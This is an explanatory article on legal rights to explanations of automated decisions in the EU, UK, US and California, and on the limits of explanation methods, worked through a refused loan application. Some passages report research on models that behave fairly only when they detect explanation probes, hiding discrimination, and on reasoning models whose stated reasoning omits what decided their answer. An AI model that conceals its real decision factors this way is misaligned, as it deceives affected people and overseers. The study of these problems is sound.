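The Court of Justice interprets EU law but leaves the dispute itself to the national court, so CK's case went back to Vienna. Before the case was decided, the Austrian data protection authority warned the trade association for financial service providers, in a letter of 11 March 2025, that a general description of credit scoring would probably not be enough (Datenschutzbehörde, 2025). Explanations had to address the person's own case, and companies that claimed secrecy would have to show the authority the information.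 The authority added that it could fine companies that failed to comply.

The authority applied a similar standard that September, in a case about a man who had been refused an energy contract. The decision, published in redacted form by the privacy group noyb (2025), gave the credit agency four weeks to disclose which of his data it had used, the statistical principles behind the score and the importance of each input.

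Austria's highest administrative court has since limited who can demand such an explanation. On 11 June 2026, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026) ruled on the case of a man whose credit score a mail-order company had requested in 2019. A bad score could lead the company to automatically refuse payment by invoice or instalments. The lower court had treated that possibility as sufficient, without establishing whether the company had made such a decision about him. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof overturned the ruling because Article 15(1)(h) requires a specific automated decision that significantly affected the person.

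On the same day, the court ruled in a parallel case that general economic statistics do not become personal data just because an agency uses them to calculate someone's score. PPC Land's *Statistical credit score inputs fall outside GDPR, Austrian court rules* (2026) explains that the ruling limits what people can obtain as a copy of their data. The court did not decide whether an agency might have to disclose the same statistics when explaining its logic.

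Germany's Federal Court of Justice took a similar approach to SCHUFA on 21 October 2026. It set aside four judgments against the company and sent the cases back to Dresden. But *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court* (Rijo, 2026) reports that if a score was decisive, the company must still explain how it rated each type of data and weighed the ratings against each other. A general claim of secrecy is not enough to refuse. However, the court doubted whether this duty covers the "base score", which SCHUFA calculates only for consumers themselves.

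The court also made it easier to prove that a score was decisive. Hubrig (2026), in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut*, explains that if a company rejects someone shortly after receiving their score from SCHUFA, courts will presume that the score was the reason. The person no longer needs evidence of how the company made its decision. But Hubrig objects that people can examine the calculation only after it has harmed them, which turns a right to control one's data into a way of limiting the damage.

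The GDPR itself offers some support for Hubrig's objection. The Court of Justice has said that Article 15(1)(h) forms a whole with the duties in Articles 13 and 14, which apply before there is any decision. But a controller cannot explain a particular result until there is one. The German and Austrian rulings would cause the loan applicant little difficulty after the refusal. If the applicant asked before the decision, they could still obtain the record of the missed payment, but perhaps not an explanation of how much it would count.

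### The UK duty to explain the decision

People in the EU have to ask for an explanation under Article 15. In the UK, Article 22C requires controllers to provide "information about decisions" as one of the four safeguards. Under the ICO's draft guidance of March 2026, controllers must do this without being asked. The statute does not list what the information must contain, so much of the detail comes from the draft guidance, which the ICO could still change.

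Under the draft, a controller must explain how it reached the decision about this particular person and what the actual impact is. It should also say:

- which factors contributed to the decision
- whether the system used profiling
- whether data from another controller influenced the outcome

The controller must also explain how to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the decision. The ICO wants people to receive these instructions with the decision, when they are most likely to need them.

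For a loan, the ICO suggests that people may need to know what data the system processed, what period the data covered and which risk factors it identified. Knowing the period could help an applicant spot an error, such as a missed payment from two years ago at an address where they have lived for less than a year. If they were also told that the entry came from a credit agency, they would know where to send a correction request.

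A controller can explain only what it has recorded. The ICO therefore recommends systems that produce an audit trail of the main points in the decision and the factors considered at each one. A lender that stored only the score of 503 might not be able to reconstruct the reasons later, especially if the agency had since updated the applicant's file.

The draft gives controllers a practical reason to explain their decisions clearly. People who receive unclear information may request a review just to find out what happened, and someone then has to carry out that review.

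### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

Since the 1970s, American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which prohibits discrimination in lending, they must normally notify an applicant of the outcome within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If they refuse, they must send an *adverse action notice* that states the principal reasons or tells the applicant how to request them.

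Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires the reasons to be specific. A lender cannot just say that the applicant failed to reach its pass mark. But the official commentary says that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help, and it does not require lenders to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. For example, a lender can give "length of residence" as a reason without saying that the applicant had moved too recently.

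The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator, said in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) that lenders using complex algorithms must still give specific reasons, and that a model's opacity does not excuse them. In a second circular in 2023, it warned lenders not to pick the closest reason from its sample form if that was not the real one. FedFin's *AI Adverse-Action Requirements* notes that the CFPB also held lenders responsible when another company supplied the model. This avoids the gap in the SCHUFA case, where the bank might have had to explain a score that only the agency understood.

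The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with 65 other guidance documents. Its list, *Withdrawn Guidance*, includes the 2022 circular, and Forvis Mazars' *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements* (2025) includes the 2023 one. The withdrawal did not repeal the Act or the regulation, neither of which contains an exception for complex models. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025) advises lawyers on how they can still use the withdrawn documents in court.

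The CFPB amended Regulation B in April 2026, effective 21 July. None of the three main changes listed in Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) removes the duty to give reasons. However, the amendments eliminate the "effects test", under which a lending rule that looked neutral could be discriminatory because of its results.

This makes the reasons less useful to some applicants. If a notice revealed that the lender penalised applicants for moving recently, and the penalty fell mainly on a minority group, an applicant could previously have challenged it under the effects test. This regulation makes such a challenge much harder.

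The FCRA adds separate duties if the lender relied on a credit report. The lender must name the agency that supplied the report and say that the agency did not make the decision. It must also tell the applicant that they have 60 days to request a free copy of their report and that they can dispute any mistakes in it.

### Three answers to the same refusal

Suppose the lender refuses the applicant under each set of rules. In the EU, it could send this invented reply to a request under Article 15(1)(h):

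> We used your income of €36,000, one missed payment reported by a credit agency, and your move within the past year. A higher income raises the score, while missed payments and recent moves lower it. You scored 503 and needed 540. Without the missed payment, you would have scored 548 and we would have approved the loan.

In the UK, a message that followed the ICO's draft would arrive with the refusal:

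> Our software has refused your loan application. It profiled your finances using your application form and credit agency records for the past six years. Your recent move and a missed payment two years ago, which the agency reported, counted against you. You can reply to this message to send evidence, ask a loan officer to review the decision or contest it.

In the United States, the central part of the notice could be much shorter:

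> We cannot approve your application. The main reasons are your length of residence and delinquent credit obligations. We used a report from the credit agency named below, but the agency did not make this decision. You can get a free copy of the report from the agency within 60 days and dispute any errors.

Only the EU reply shows that the missed payment alone made the difference, but the applicant has to request it and may wait up to three months. The lender might also choose a less helpful comparison, such as the higher income.

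The UK message comes sooner and contains a date that should make the applicant suspicious. The draft does not expressly require the lender to say what would have changed the result, so the applicant may not realise that correcting one entry would be enough.

The American notice does not say how much either factor mattered. An applicant who saw "length of residence" first might conclude that they had to wait until they had lived there longer. But the notice directs them to the agency, where they can find the previous tenant's bill without first asking the lender where the information came from.

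The American lender would owe this notice even if a loan officer had made the decision. In the EU and the UK, that officer's meaningful involvement would remove the specific duty to explain the outcome. An applicant there could still request a copy of their data, but would have to work out which entry had led to the refusal.

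## Can explanation methods deliver what the law promises?

A lender that uses a three-input formula can easily explain why an applicant scored 503. Many organisations use machine-learning models with hundreds or thousands of inputs, and even the developers cannot tell from the model why it produced a particular result. Researchers in explainable AI (XAI) have therefore developed *post-hoc* methods, which calculate an explanation after the decision, usually by changing the inputs and recording how the output changes. These methods can often indicate which inputs mattered, but they become less reliable as models grow more complex, and they cannot show whether an input is true.

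### Counterfactual explanations

To find a counterfactual explanation, software searches for a case that resembles the applicant's but has a different outcome. Three single changes would have brought the loan applicant up to the pass mark of 540:

| Change | New score | What the applicant might do |
|---|---|---|
| No missed payment | 548 | Check the entry and find that it belongs to someone else |
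| Move more than a year ago | 563 | Wait and apply again |
| Income of about €48,400 | 540 | Look for a better-paid job |

Only the first change points towards the mistake, but software often chooses the "closest" counterfactual. To find it, the software must compare euros with missed payments, for example by dividing each change by the amount that input typically varies between applicants. Suppose incomes typically vary by €15,000 and missed payments by 0.5. Earning €12,400 more then counts as a change of about 0.8 and removing one missed payment as a change of 2, so the software would advise the applicant to earn more.

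Counterfactuals are easy to produce and do not require access to a model's internals. But *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) concludes that they are an inefficient way to detect errors in data or computation. The loan case suggests that this is because the search starts from the record on file and does not favour changes that would correct it. *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021) had already warned that counterfactuals were unlikely to give people enough information to contest a decision in court.

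Whether a counterfactual is useful depends on what the person wants it for. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) distinguishes *recourse* from *contestability*. Someone seeking recourse accepts the decision and wants to know how to get a different one next time. Someone contesting the decision thinks it may be wrong and needs evidence to overturn it. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (Górski, 2026) gives the example of a refused applicant who is told they would have got credit if they were 50 or younger. The applicant cannot become younger, so the counterfactual offers no recourse, but it may give them grounds for a discrimination complaint.

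### Feature attribution

Feature attribution divides a model's output among its inputs. The best-known method uses Shapley values, which were developed in game theory to divide a team's winnings among its players. To explain a refusal, the calculation starts with an average applicant's inputs, replaces them one at a time with the refused applicant's, and records how much the score changes each time. The effect of one input may depend on which others have already changed, so the method averages the results over every possible order.

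Suppose the lender's average applicant earns €40,000, has 0.2 missed payments and has a 15% chance of having moved recently. The average score is 500 + 120 − 9 − 9 = 602, which is 99 points more than the refused applicant's. The Shapley values account for the difference:

- **Income:** 3 × (36 − 40) = −12
- **Missed payment:** −45 × (1 − 0.2) = −36
- **Recent move:** −60 × (1 − 0.15) = −51

The order makes no difference here, because the formula simply adds and subtracts points for each input.

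The largest factor is the move, which did happen. The missed payment comes second, and nothing marks it as false. The attribution would be the same if the applicant had missed the payment, because it describes how the formula used the record. To expose the mistake, someone needs to know who lived at the address when the bill went unpaid, and the formula doesn't contain that information. A more sophisticated attribution method would have the same problem.

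The applicant could also misread the figures. The attribution compares them with an average applicant, who has 0.2 missed payments, not with someone who has none. With no missed payments, they would have scored 548. But they might add the 36 points back to 503, get 539, and conclude that they would still have failed by one point.

### Comparisons, shortcuts and complex models

The choice of comparison, or *baseline*, can change which factor looks most important. The lender might compare the applicant with other renters instead, who on average earn €32,000, have 0.2 missed payments and have a 50% chance of having moved recently:

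| | Compared with all applicants | Compared with renters |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 602 | 557 |
| Income | −12 | +12 |
| Missed payment | −36 | −36 |
| Recent move | −51 | −30 |
| Applicant's score | 503 | 503 |

The applicant's income now counts in their favour, and the missed payment is the largest factor against them. Both columns are correct. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), which classifies the ways attribution goes wrong, traces many failures to unstated choices like this one. Another common failure is to treat an attribution as a causal claim, for example that moving house makes people less likely to repay.

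In more complex models, inputs also interact. Suppose the lender deducted another 40 points from anyone with both a missed payment and a recent move, so that this applicant scored 463. Someone with the same income and neither problem would score 608. The missed payment lowers the score by 45 points if the calculation adds it first, and by 85 if the move is already included, so its Shapley value is the average, −65. An applicant who added 65 back would expect a score of 528 and another refusal. Removing the missed-payment entry would actually restore 85 points, raising the score to 548.

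Different methods can also give different results. LIME, another popular method, creates many slightly altered versions of the applicant, runs them through the model and fits a simple equation to the results. With the lender's original formula, LIME would attribute a loss of 45 points to a missed payment, whereas the Shapley value is 36. Both figures are correct, because LIME measures the effect of one more missed payment and the Shapley value measures a difference from the average. With complex models, methods may differ on which inputs matter most, and a recipient has no easy way to tell which one to rely on.

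An explanation is *faithful* if it correctly describes how the model reached its result. LIME's simple equation may not be faithful. Suppose a model deducts 50 points from everyone earning less than €35,000 and otherwise ignores income. An applicant earning €36,000 would gain nothing from a pay rise. But if LIME fits a straight line to cases around €36,000, the line may show the score rising a little with each extra €1,000.

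Shapley values involve shortcuts too. The number of combinations of old and new values doubles with each input, so three inputs produce eight combinations and 300 produce more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Software can calculate exact Shapley values quickly for some kinds of model, and otherwise estimates them from a sample of combinations. Many of the combinations describe people who could not exist, such as a 19-year-old with 20 years of credit history, and the model's output for them may be erratic.

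A dishonest controller could exploit this. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Dylan Slack and colleagues built models that discriminated against real people but made unbiased predictions when they detected the artificial cases that explanation software generates. The resulting explanations could hide the discrimination.

Even an explanation given in good faith may credit an input that has nothing to do with the outcome the model predicts. *Feature salience* (2026) cites research showing that attribution methods systematically do this with "suppressor" inputs, which help a model cancel out noise in other data. For example, Christmas bonuses might inflate the income of people who apply for a loan in January, so a model might learn to deduct a few points that month. The attribution would then list January as a reason for refusal, although the month has no bearing on whether anyone repays.

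Explanations can also be unstable. *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) warns that two nearly identical cases can get the same prediction but very different explanations, and argues that an explanation that varies arbitrarily is worse than none. That seems too strong when the only alternative is a refusal with no explanation. Even a badly ordered list of factors might prompt the loan applicant to check the missed payment, though a list that left the payment out could do real harm.

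### What an explanation can prove about a model

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, ask how much an explanation of one decision reveals about a model. They compare all the models that could have produced the score with those that could have produced both the score and the explanation. The explanation is informative if the second set allows fewer possible outcomes for other cases. Otherwise, the recipient learns nothing reliable about how the model would treat other people, or how it would treat the recipient's own case if their circumstances changed.

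Günther and colleagues proved that Shapley values are uninformative in this sense if the model could be a decision tree of any depth. Ordinary counterfactuals are uninformative for a broad class of smooth models. Collecting any finite number of explanations does not solve the problem, because a sufficiently flexible model could match all of them and still behave in any way elsewhere. The same methods become informative if the recipient knows that the model is simple, such as a shallow tree.

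A counterfactual is also informative if it is guaranteed to be the closest case with a different outcome, because every closer case must then have the same outcome as the applicant's case. But practical software looks for a nearby case without guaranteeing that it is the nearest.

In the loan case, a counterfactual might show that the applicant would pass with an income of €48,400. They would also pass with €49,000 under the lender's formula, but an unrestricted model might reject them at that income, so they could not rely on the advice if their new salary differed slightly from €48,400. Lenders would be unlikely to use such an erratic model knowingly, but the proof concerns what an explanation guarantees. Günther and colleagues accept that uninformative explanations can still be useful as rough guides, for example to developers looking for faults.

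The result is also less of a problem for people who dispute a fact. The loan applicant needs to know only how the model would treat their own file without the false entry, not how it treats other cases. The lender can find this out by running the model on that file.

### The reasons that language models give

Language models can write fluent, plausible reasons that had no part in the result. Suppose the lender gave a language model the score of 503 and asked it to write the refusal letter. It might write that the applicant had asked to borrow too much, but the formula does not include the size of the loan. The lender could prevent this particular mistake by giving the model the three inputs and their effects, then checking the letter against them.

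Checking is harder when the language model makes the decision itself. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions and, when a hint changed a model's answer, checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning did so 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1's 39%. Newer models have replaced both, so the percentages may no longer apply, but the results show that a detailed account of a model's reasoning can omit the factor that decided its answer.

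In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025), Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks report a similar problem in hiring. They asked several leading language models to screen job applicants, and added realistic details such as a description of the company's culture. Interview rates then differed by up to 12% between groups, favouring Black over white candidates and women over men. The models' written reasoning gave no sign of this bias. The researchers could detect it only by varying the candidates' apparent race or gender and comparing the decisions.

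An explanation may also be clearer for some people than for others. *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) offers a way to measure whether the quality of a model's justifications differs between demographic groups, without access to the model's internals. This is separate from faithfulness, because a model could give everyone equally clear but untrue reasons.

Some automated scores are too erratic for any explanation to help much. Privacy International's *Humanless Resources?*, an investigation published in July 2026, tested two AI recruitment platforms and found that the same algorithm could give identical CVs a different score each time. If a candidate gets 58 on Monday and 66 on Tuesday with the same CV, it means very little to say that one more qualification would have added five points. Privacy International also found little or no explanation of how the platforms calculated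 their scores.

### A regulatory fiction?

Górski, a Polish researcher in law and computing, objects to technical explanations even when they are accurate, because consumers often cannot act on mathematical weights or a list of influential inputs. The company can say it has complied with the law, but the consumer is no better off, which Górski calls a "regulatory fiction".

Górski's alternative is "justifiable AI". Philosophers of science distinguish how someone reaches a conclusion from how they justify it to others. A judge has to give reasons, based on the facts and the law, that the parties can dispute and a higher court can examine, but isn't expected to describe their brain activity while deciding the case. In Górski's view, a bank that refuses an applicant should likewise set out the facts, the relevant rules and the argument that connects them to the refusal. Reporting that a scoring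 system rated the applicant poorly is not enough, just as a court cannot decide a case merely by noting what an expert concluded.

For the loan applicant, this would mean that the lender had to justify the 60-point deduction as well as disclose it. The lender might say that people who have recently moved default more often. The applicant could reply that they moved for a permanent job, or ask to see the evidence. An attribution of −51 shows how much the move counted but not why it should count, so it gives the applicant no justification to dispute.

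*Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects* (Kolarova and Schmude, 2025) also calls for justifications, which they believe influence whether people accept or contest a decision. *An Uninterpretable Right* goes further and argues that rights to explanation are misleading because legal and machine reasoning do not match.

An organisation can write a convincing justification for almost any decision. If a model refused someone because of their postcode, the bank might still justify the refusal convincingly by citing their income and debts. Judges can also do this, but a judge who has to give reasons may realise that the decision was wrong and change it, whereas a model will not. A justification therefore has to rest on the factors that the system actually used, which EU law already requires a controller to explain. Górski's approach also needs faithful technical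 methods to find out what those factors were.

Lawyers and computer scientists have tried to work out which explanation methods would satisfy the law. *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?* (Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues, 2024) examined several areas of European law and concluded that each required different properties of an explanation. It found that existing methods fell short, especially on correctness. Fresz also worked on a 2026 systematic review of research linking law and computer science, whose title refers to a "translation gap" between the two fields. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026) is more optimistic that methods can be matched to legal duties. A legal expert translated the duties into technical properties such as faithfulness and robustness, which the team used to rank the methods by their potential for compliance.

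### Which evidence could overturn a decision?

Freiesleben and colleagues give a more precise version of the complaint that explanations do not help people contest decisions. They accept that explanations can reveal suspicious behaviour. For example, a counterfactual might show a rejected applicant that an almost identical applicant would have got the loan. If the two should be treated alike, one of the decisions must be wrong, but it could be the other applicant's approval.

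LIME and Anchors have similar proven limits. Anchors finds a simple rule under which the model nearly always gives the same answer. LIME might show that a higher income lowers an applicant's estimated chance of repaying, which suggests that the model is inaccurate somewhere near their case, but the decision about them could still be right. Most models make mistakes somewhere, so a lender has little reason to reverse a refusal on this evidence.

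Instead, Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that should persuade a decision-maker by its own standards.

The most straightforward case is incorrect data. If the applicant can prove that the missed payment is not theirs, and the lender's software approves the loan when that payment is removed from the data, the lender cannot defend the refusal without doubting its own model. The loan applicant has this kind of evidence.

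**Disagreement between equally good models** is evidence too. Developers make many arbitrary choices when they train a model, such as the random numbers that the training starts from. Other choices would have produced models that are just as accurate overall but disagree about some people. Suppose a lender trains 100 such models, and 30 would approve an applicant while 70 would refuse. Whichever answer the data really supports, at least 30 of the models are wrong about this person. In general:

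Chance that the decision is wrong ≥ the smaller of the share approving and the share refusing

An applicant who learned that the figure was 30% would have a strong argument for a closer look. The argument would be weaker if all 100 models agreed. However, the proof assumes that the data is correct. If all the models relied on the previous tenant's missed payment, they might all refuse the applicant, and their agreement would give the lender false confidence.

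The last kind is **overruling evidence**, relevant facts that the model did not use, such as the new permanent job. Decisions based on more evidence should on average be at least as accurate, provided the decision-maker uses it properly. But the lender's software cannot calculate what difference the job makes, so using this kind of evidence depends on human intervention.

Freiesleben and colleagues say that EU law arguably already entitles people to all this evidence. They acknowledge that training extra models and answering every submission would be expensive. Their account works best when both sides want the right answer. A lender that profits from accurate decisions has some reason to correct a mistake, but a benefits agency under pressure to cut spending may have much less.

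### Simple models and what-if tests

The most direct way to get a faithful explanation is to use a model that people can read. Tech Policy Press' *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decisionmaking* gives the example of a decision tree for loans, in which people can trace each step. The lender's points formula is another *inherently interpretable* model. The formula itself is the explanation, so no separate program is needed to estimate how it works.

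In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin called on organisations to stop using post-hoc explanations of opaque models for important decisions. Opponents reply that a simpler model may be less accurate and so give more people the wrong decision. In a 2018 competition, the credit-scoring company FICO asked teams to explain opaque models that predicted loan repayment. Rudin's team entered an interpretable model instead and reported that it was about as accurate as the opaque ones. The competition used only one dataset, but it came from lending, and Górski notes that banks already tend to prefer simpler models that are accurate enough.

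Images, speech and free text are much harder to model with a short formula. But for the structured data on most loan and benefit forms, a lender or agency should at least have to show that an opaque model performs significantly better than a short formula. The proofs by Günther and colleagues strengthen this argument, because post-hoc explanations are most reliable when the model is already simple.

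A lender could also take a middle course by using a complex model but restricting it so that a higher income never lowers the score. An applicant who knew this could conclude that, if €48,400 would be enough, €49,000 would be too. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) proposes attaching to each explanation a card that sets out its limits. A card for the loan applicant's attribution might state that the figures compare the applicant with an average one, and that the lender has not checked whether the data is true.

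Interpretable models do not correct false records. The loan applicant's refusal came from a formula that anyone could follow. *Escaping the "Interpreter's Trap"* argues for interpretable models but accepts that people also need a working way to contest decisions.

A what-if test would help more with this kind of mistake. Freiesleben and colleagues propose letting people run a limited number of alternative inputs through the model. The loan applicant, who believes they have never missed a payment, would enter an income of €36,000, no missed payments and a recent move. The result would be 548, an approval. They would then know that the lender's file differed from what they had entered, even before seeing it. Neither the Shapley values nor the advice to earn more would have revealed this.

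Lenders may worry that a few well-chosen tests would reveal their formula, just as comparing several applicants' scores could. They could reduce this risk by showing only whether the applicant would pass, or by letting applicants test only facts they claim are true. Regulators could run more extensive tests, such as changing only a person's name or nationality, or submitting the same file twice.

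Some organisations may prefer not to see explanations of automated decisions. Chan (2026), in *Preference for Explainable AI*, found that participants acting as lenders avoided explanations when their bonuses depended on repayment. This is a reason not to leave the choice of explanation entirely to the lender.

### Do explanations help the people affected?

Researchers have often studied whether explanations make people feel fairly treated. In *"It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage"* (2018), Reuben Binns and colleagues showed people hypothetical decisions about loans, insurance and other matters, with different styles of explanation. The style affected people's sense of justice mainly when they could compare several styles, but someone who has been refused a loan normally sees only one.

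Mireia Yurrita and colleagues (2023) tested explanations, human oversight and a chance to contest the decision in a loan scenario with 267 participants. People who received explanations felt better informed, and those who could contest the decision thought the procedure was fairer. The researchers found no evidence that human oversight changed either perception.

Explanations can increase people's trust in a decision without helping them find mistakes in it. ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a press release about research at University College Dublin, reports that explaining how the AI worked increased trust in unfavourable rulings and reduced people's intention to appeal. Fewer appeals save time and money if the rulings are right. But if explanations reassure people equally when rulings are wrong, fewer errors will reach anyone who can correct them.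 Reviewers may be susceptible too. *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) reports on a study of 228 evaluators in which explanations may have led to worse decisions than recommendations alone.

Some evidence suggests that explanations can help people notice unfairness. Jonathan Dodge and colleagues (2019) asked about 160 online workers to judge a system that predicted reoffending. Different styles of explanation exposed different problems. For example, an explanation of one person's case could reveal inconsistent treatment that a general description of the model did not. But the workers were judging other people's cases and did not have to prove anything to the organisation responsible.

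Even people with legal training can find technical explanations hard to use. In *The explanation dialogues* (2025), legal experts examined explanations of an automated credit decision. The experts found the explanations hard to understand and lacking in information, and saw problems with using them to exercise legal rights, although some were more optimistic than others. Górski reports similar reactions from lawyers who saw passages of text with the most influential words highlighted. They were used to facts and chains of argument, and did not know what to make of the highlighting.

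Showing people their data has a better record of uncovering errors than explanation methods have. In a study that the US Federal Trade Commission completed in 2012, 1,001 consumers reviewed their credit reports with a researcher's help. About a quarter (262) found at least one possible mistake that could affect their credit score. After they disputed the entries, credit agencies changed the reports of 206 people, and 129 of them saw their score change. The participants could compare the record with their own lives, which no explanation method can do. However, the study did not compare the reports with counterfactuals or attributions, and most people who are refused credit don't have a researcher's help.

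## How do other laws arrange the same protections?

Under Article 22 of the GDPR and the UK rules that replaced it, most of the special duties on automated decisions do not apply if a person took a meaningful part in the decision. Other laws draw this line differently, and some apply even when a person makes the final decision. They also differ in which decisions they cover, what the person must do, what the organisation must disclose and when, and who enforces the rules.

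### The EU AI Act

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, regulates AI systems as products and also places duties on the organisations that use them. Most of these duties concern *high-risk* systems. Annex III lists the stand-alone kinds, including systems that assess people's creditworthiness, screen job applicants, evaluate employees or help decide who is entitled to public benefits. Listed systems that do only minor or preparatory tasks are not considered high-risk unless they profile people.

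The AI Act defines AI as systems that infer how to produce their outputs, and its recitals exclude software that only follows rules written by people. If the lender's staff chose the points in its formula, the Act would not apply to the formula, although the GDPR does. Suppose instead that the lender switches to a model trained on past loans, and a loan officer considers each score and the rest of the file before refusing anyone.

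Article 14 requires the company that develops the system, called the *provider*, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, notice malfunctions, and interpret its output or override it in a particular case. The design must also help them remain aware of automation bias. This awareness may not help much. When the Joint Research Centre's researchers warned professionals about a discriminatory model, its grades still influenced their choices.

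Article 26 places duties on the *deployer*, the organisation that uses the system (here, the lender). The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Employers must tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system in the workplace. A deployer that uses an Annex III system to make or help make decisions about people must also inform those people.

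Neither article generally requires anyone to examine individual cases. One employee could oversee thousands of credit decisions from a dashboard and step in only when something looked wrong. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, where two qualified people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. A refused loan applicant who wants human intervention still has to rely on the GDPR.

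Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of decisions that a deployer bases on output from most kinds of Annex III system. The decision must have a legal or similarly significant effect that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. On request, the deployer must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it, so it is mainly useful for decisions in which a human took part.

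The AI Act's duties depend on the kind of system and its use, so they apply even when a human makes the decision. If the loan officer has properly weighed the file, the lender owes no explanation under Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR. Under the AI Act, the lender must still tell the applicant that it uses the system, and the applicant can ask under Article 86 what part the score played. The lender might reply that the officer based the refusal on payslips rather than the score. Article 86 does not specify how much the score must have influenced the refusal, so courts will probably have to settle this.

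National market surveillance authorities, which check that products comply with EU law, enforce these rules. For banks, the authority is normally the financial regulator. A breach of the oversight duties can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. This fine does not apply to breaches of Article 86, so the penalties for those depend on national law.

The high-risk rules are not yet in force. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation published nine days earlier postponed them. Leaseurope's *New application dates high-risk AI system rules* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those embedded in products. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the delay applies to sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, which include Articles 14 and 26.

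Article 86 is in a different chapter, so it may still apply from its original date of 2 August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and Article 6, which sets out which systems are high-risk, is among the postponed provisions. A lender could therefore argue that it doesn't owe anyone an explanation under Article 86 until December 2027.

### The Platform Work Directive

The Platform Work Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2831, covers people who find work through apps, such as drivers and couriers. The EU institutions expect it to protect more than 28 million people, according to *A window of opportunity at risk*. Its rules on automated systems generally apply to the self-employed as well as employees, and cover decisions that a system makes or supports.

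Article 9 requires platforms to tell people about these systems in writing by their first working day. They must include the systems' main parameters, the relative importance of each, and the grounds for closing an account or refusing payment. The Uber and Ola drivers had to litigate until 2023 for similar information.

Under Article 10, only a human may decide to restrict, suspend or close an account, or make any other decision that does equivalent harm. The people who oversee the automated systems must have the authority to override the systems' decisions, and the platform may not punish them for doing so. At least every two years, the platform must evaluate how these systems affect workers, and must involve the workers' representatives in the evaluation.

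Article 11 gives people a right to an explanation of decisions that a system took or supported, and a contact person to discuss them with. For serious decisions, such as suspending an account, the platform must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. If the worker asks for a review, the platform has two weeks to send a reasoned reply. It must correct a decision that infringed the worker's rights, or pay compensation if correction is impossible.

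Uber argued against its 2026 fine that its suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief. That defence would not help a platform under Article 10, which has no exception for brief suspensions and would require a human to make the decision before the account was blocked. This would protect drivers from losing income to a false alarm, but a platform would need staff available day and night, and a real fraudster could keep working until someone reviewed the case.

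A platform would also gain less from involving a human in name only. If an employee approves every suspension without reading the file, the platform may breach Article 10, and it would still owe the driver written reasons and a review. Vague deactivation messages like those in the Amsterdam case would breach Article 11 whether or not the risk team had really considered the drivers' cases.

Data protection authorities enforce these rules where they concern personal data, and can impose fines as high as those under the GDPR. Labour authorities share responsibility for the directive as a whole.

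Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. It is not yet clear how many of the 27 did so on time. DLA Piper's *Germany moves forward on transposing the Platform Work Directive (update)* (2026) reports that Germany's government was still drafting its legislation in May, and CMS's undated *From gig to guarantee* notes that Hungary had taken no steps. In a country that missed the deadline, drivers generally cannot enforce the directive directly against a private platform. National courts must interpret existing law in line with it as far as they can, but drivers otherwise have to rely on the GDPR.

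### California's privacy regulations

California has two sets of rules that differ in scope. The first comes from the California Privacy Protection Agency, which regulates how businesses use consumers' data. Its regulations on automated decision-making technology took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the California Office of Administrative Law's *Notice of Approval of Regulatory Action* (2025), but businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply with them.

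The regulations cover decisions to provide or deny financial services (including lending), housing, education, work or healthcare. But the state's privacy act exempts data covered by federal financial privacy law. That exemption covers most of what consumers tell a lender when they apply for a loan, so the rules may matter more to tenants and workers than to borrowers.

A decision is covered only if technology makes it without human involvement. Faegre Drinker's *CPPA Approves Regulations on Automated Decisionmaking Technology* quotes the three conditions for human involvement: the reviewer must know how to interpret and use the output, analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. These conditions match the European ones on competence, data and authority, but include nothing on time, independence or records.

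An earlier draft also covered technology that "substantially facilitated" a human's decision. The agency says in its *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* that it narrowed the definition to focus on riskier uses, simplify compliance and align with other jurisdictions. It also removed insurance, criminal justice and essential goods and services from the list of significant decisions.

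A coalition of campaign groups objected in EPIC's *Coalition Comment to the CPPA on Rulemaking* that an employer could now "self-certify itself out of coverage", and that even a little human involvement would be enough to escape the rules. The second point overstates the problem, because a manager who only clicks a button fails the three-part test. But the employer applies the test first, and if it wrongly concludes that the manager's involvement passes, it sends no notice and the worker may never learn there was anything to dispute.

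A lettings company that lets software alone choose its tenants, for example, must first give applicants a notice explaining the software's purpose, how it works and how the company would decide if they opted out. Applicants can then opt out and have the company decide that other way. The GDPR offers no equivalent choice at this stage, since its safeguards for an individual case mostly apply after the decision.

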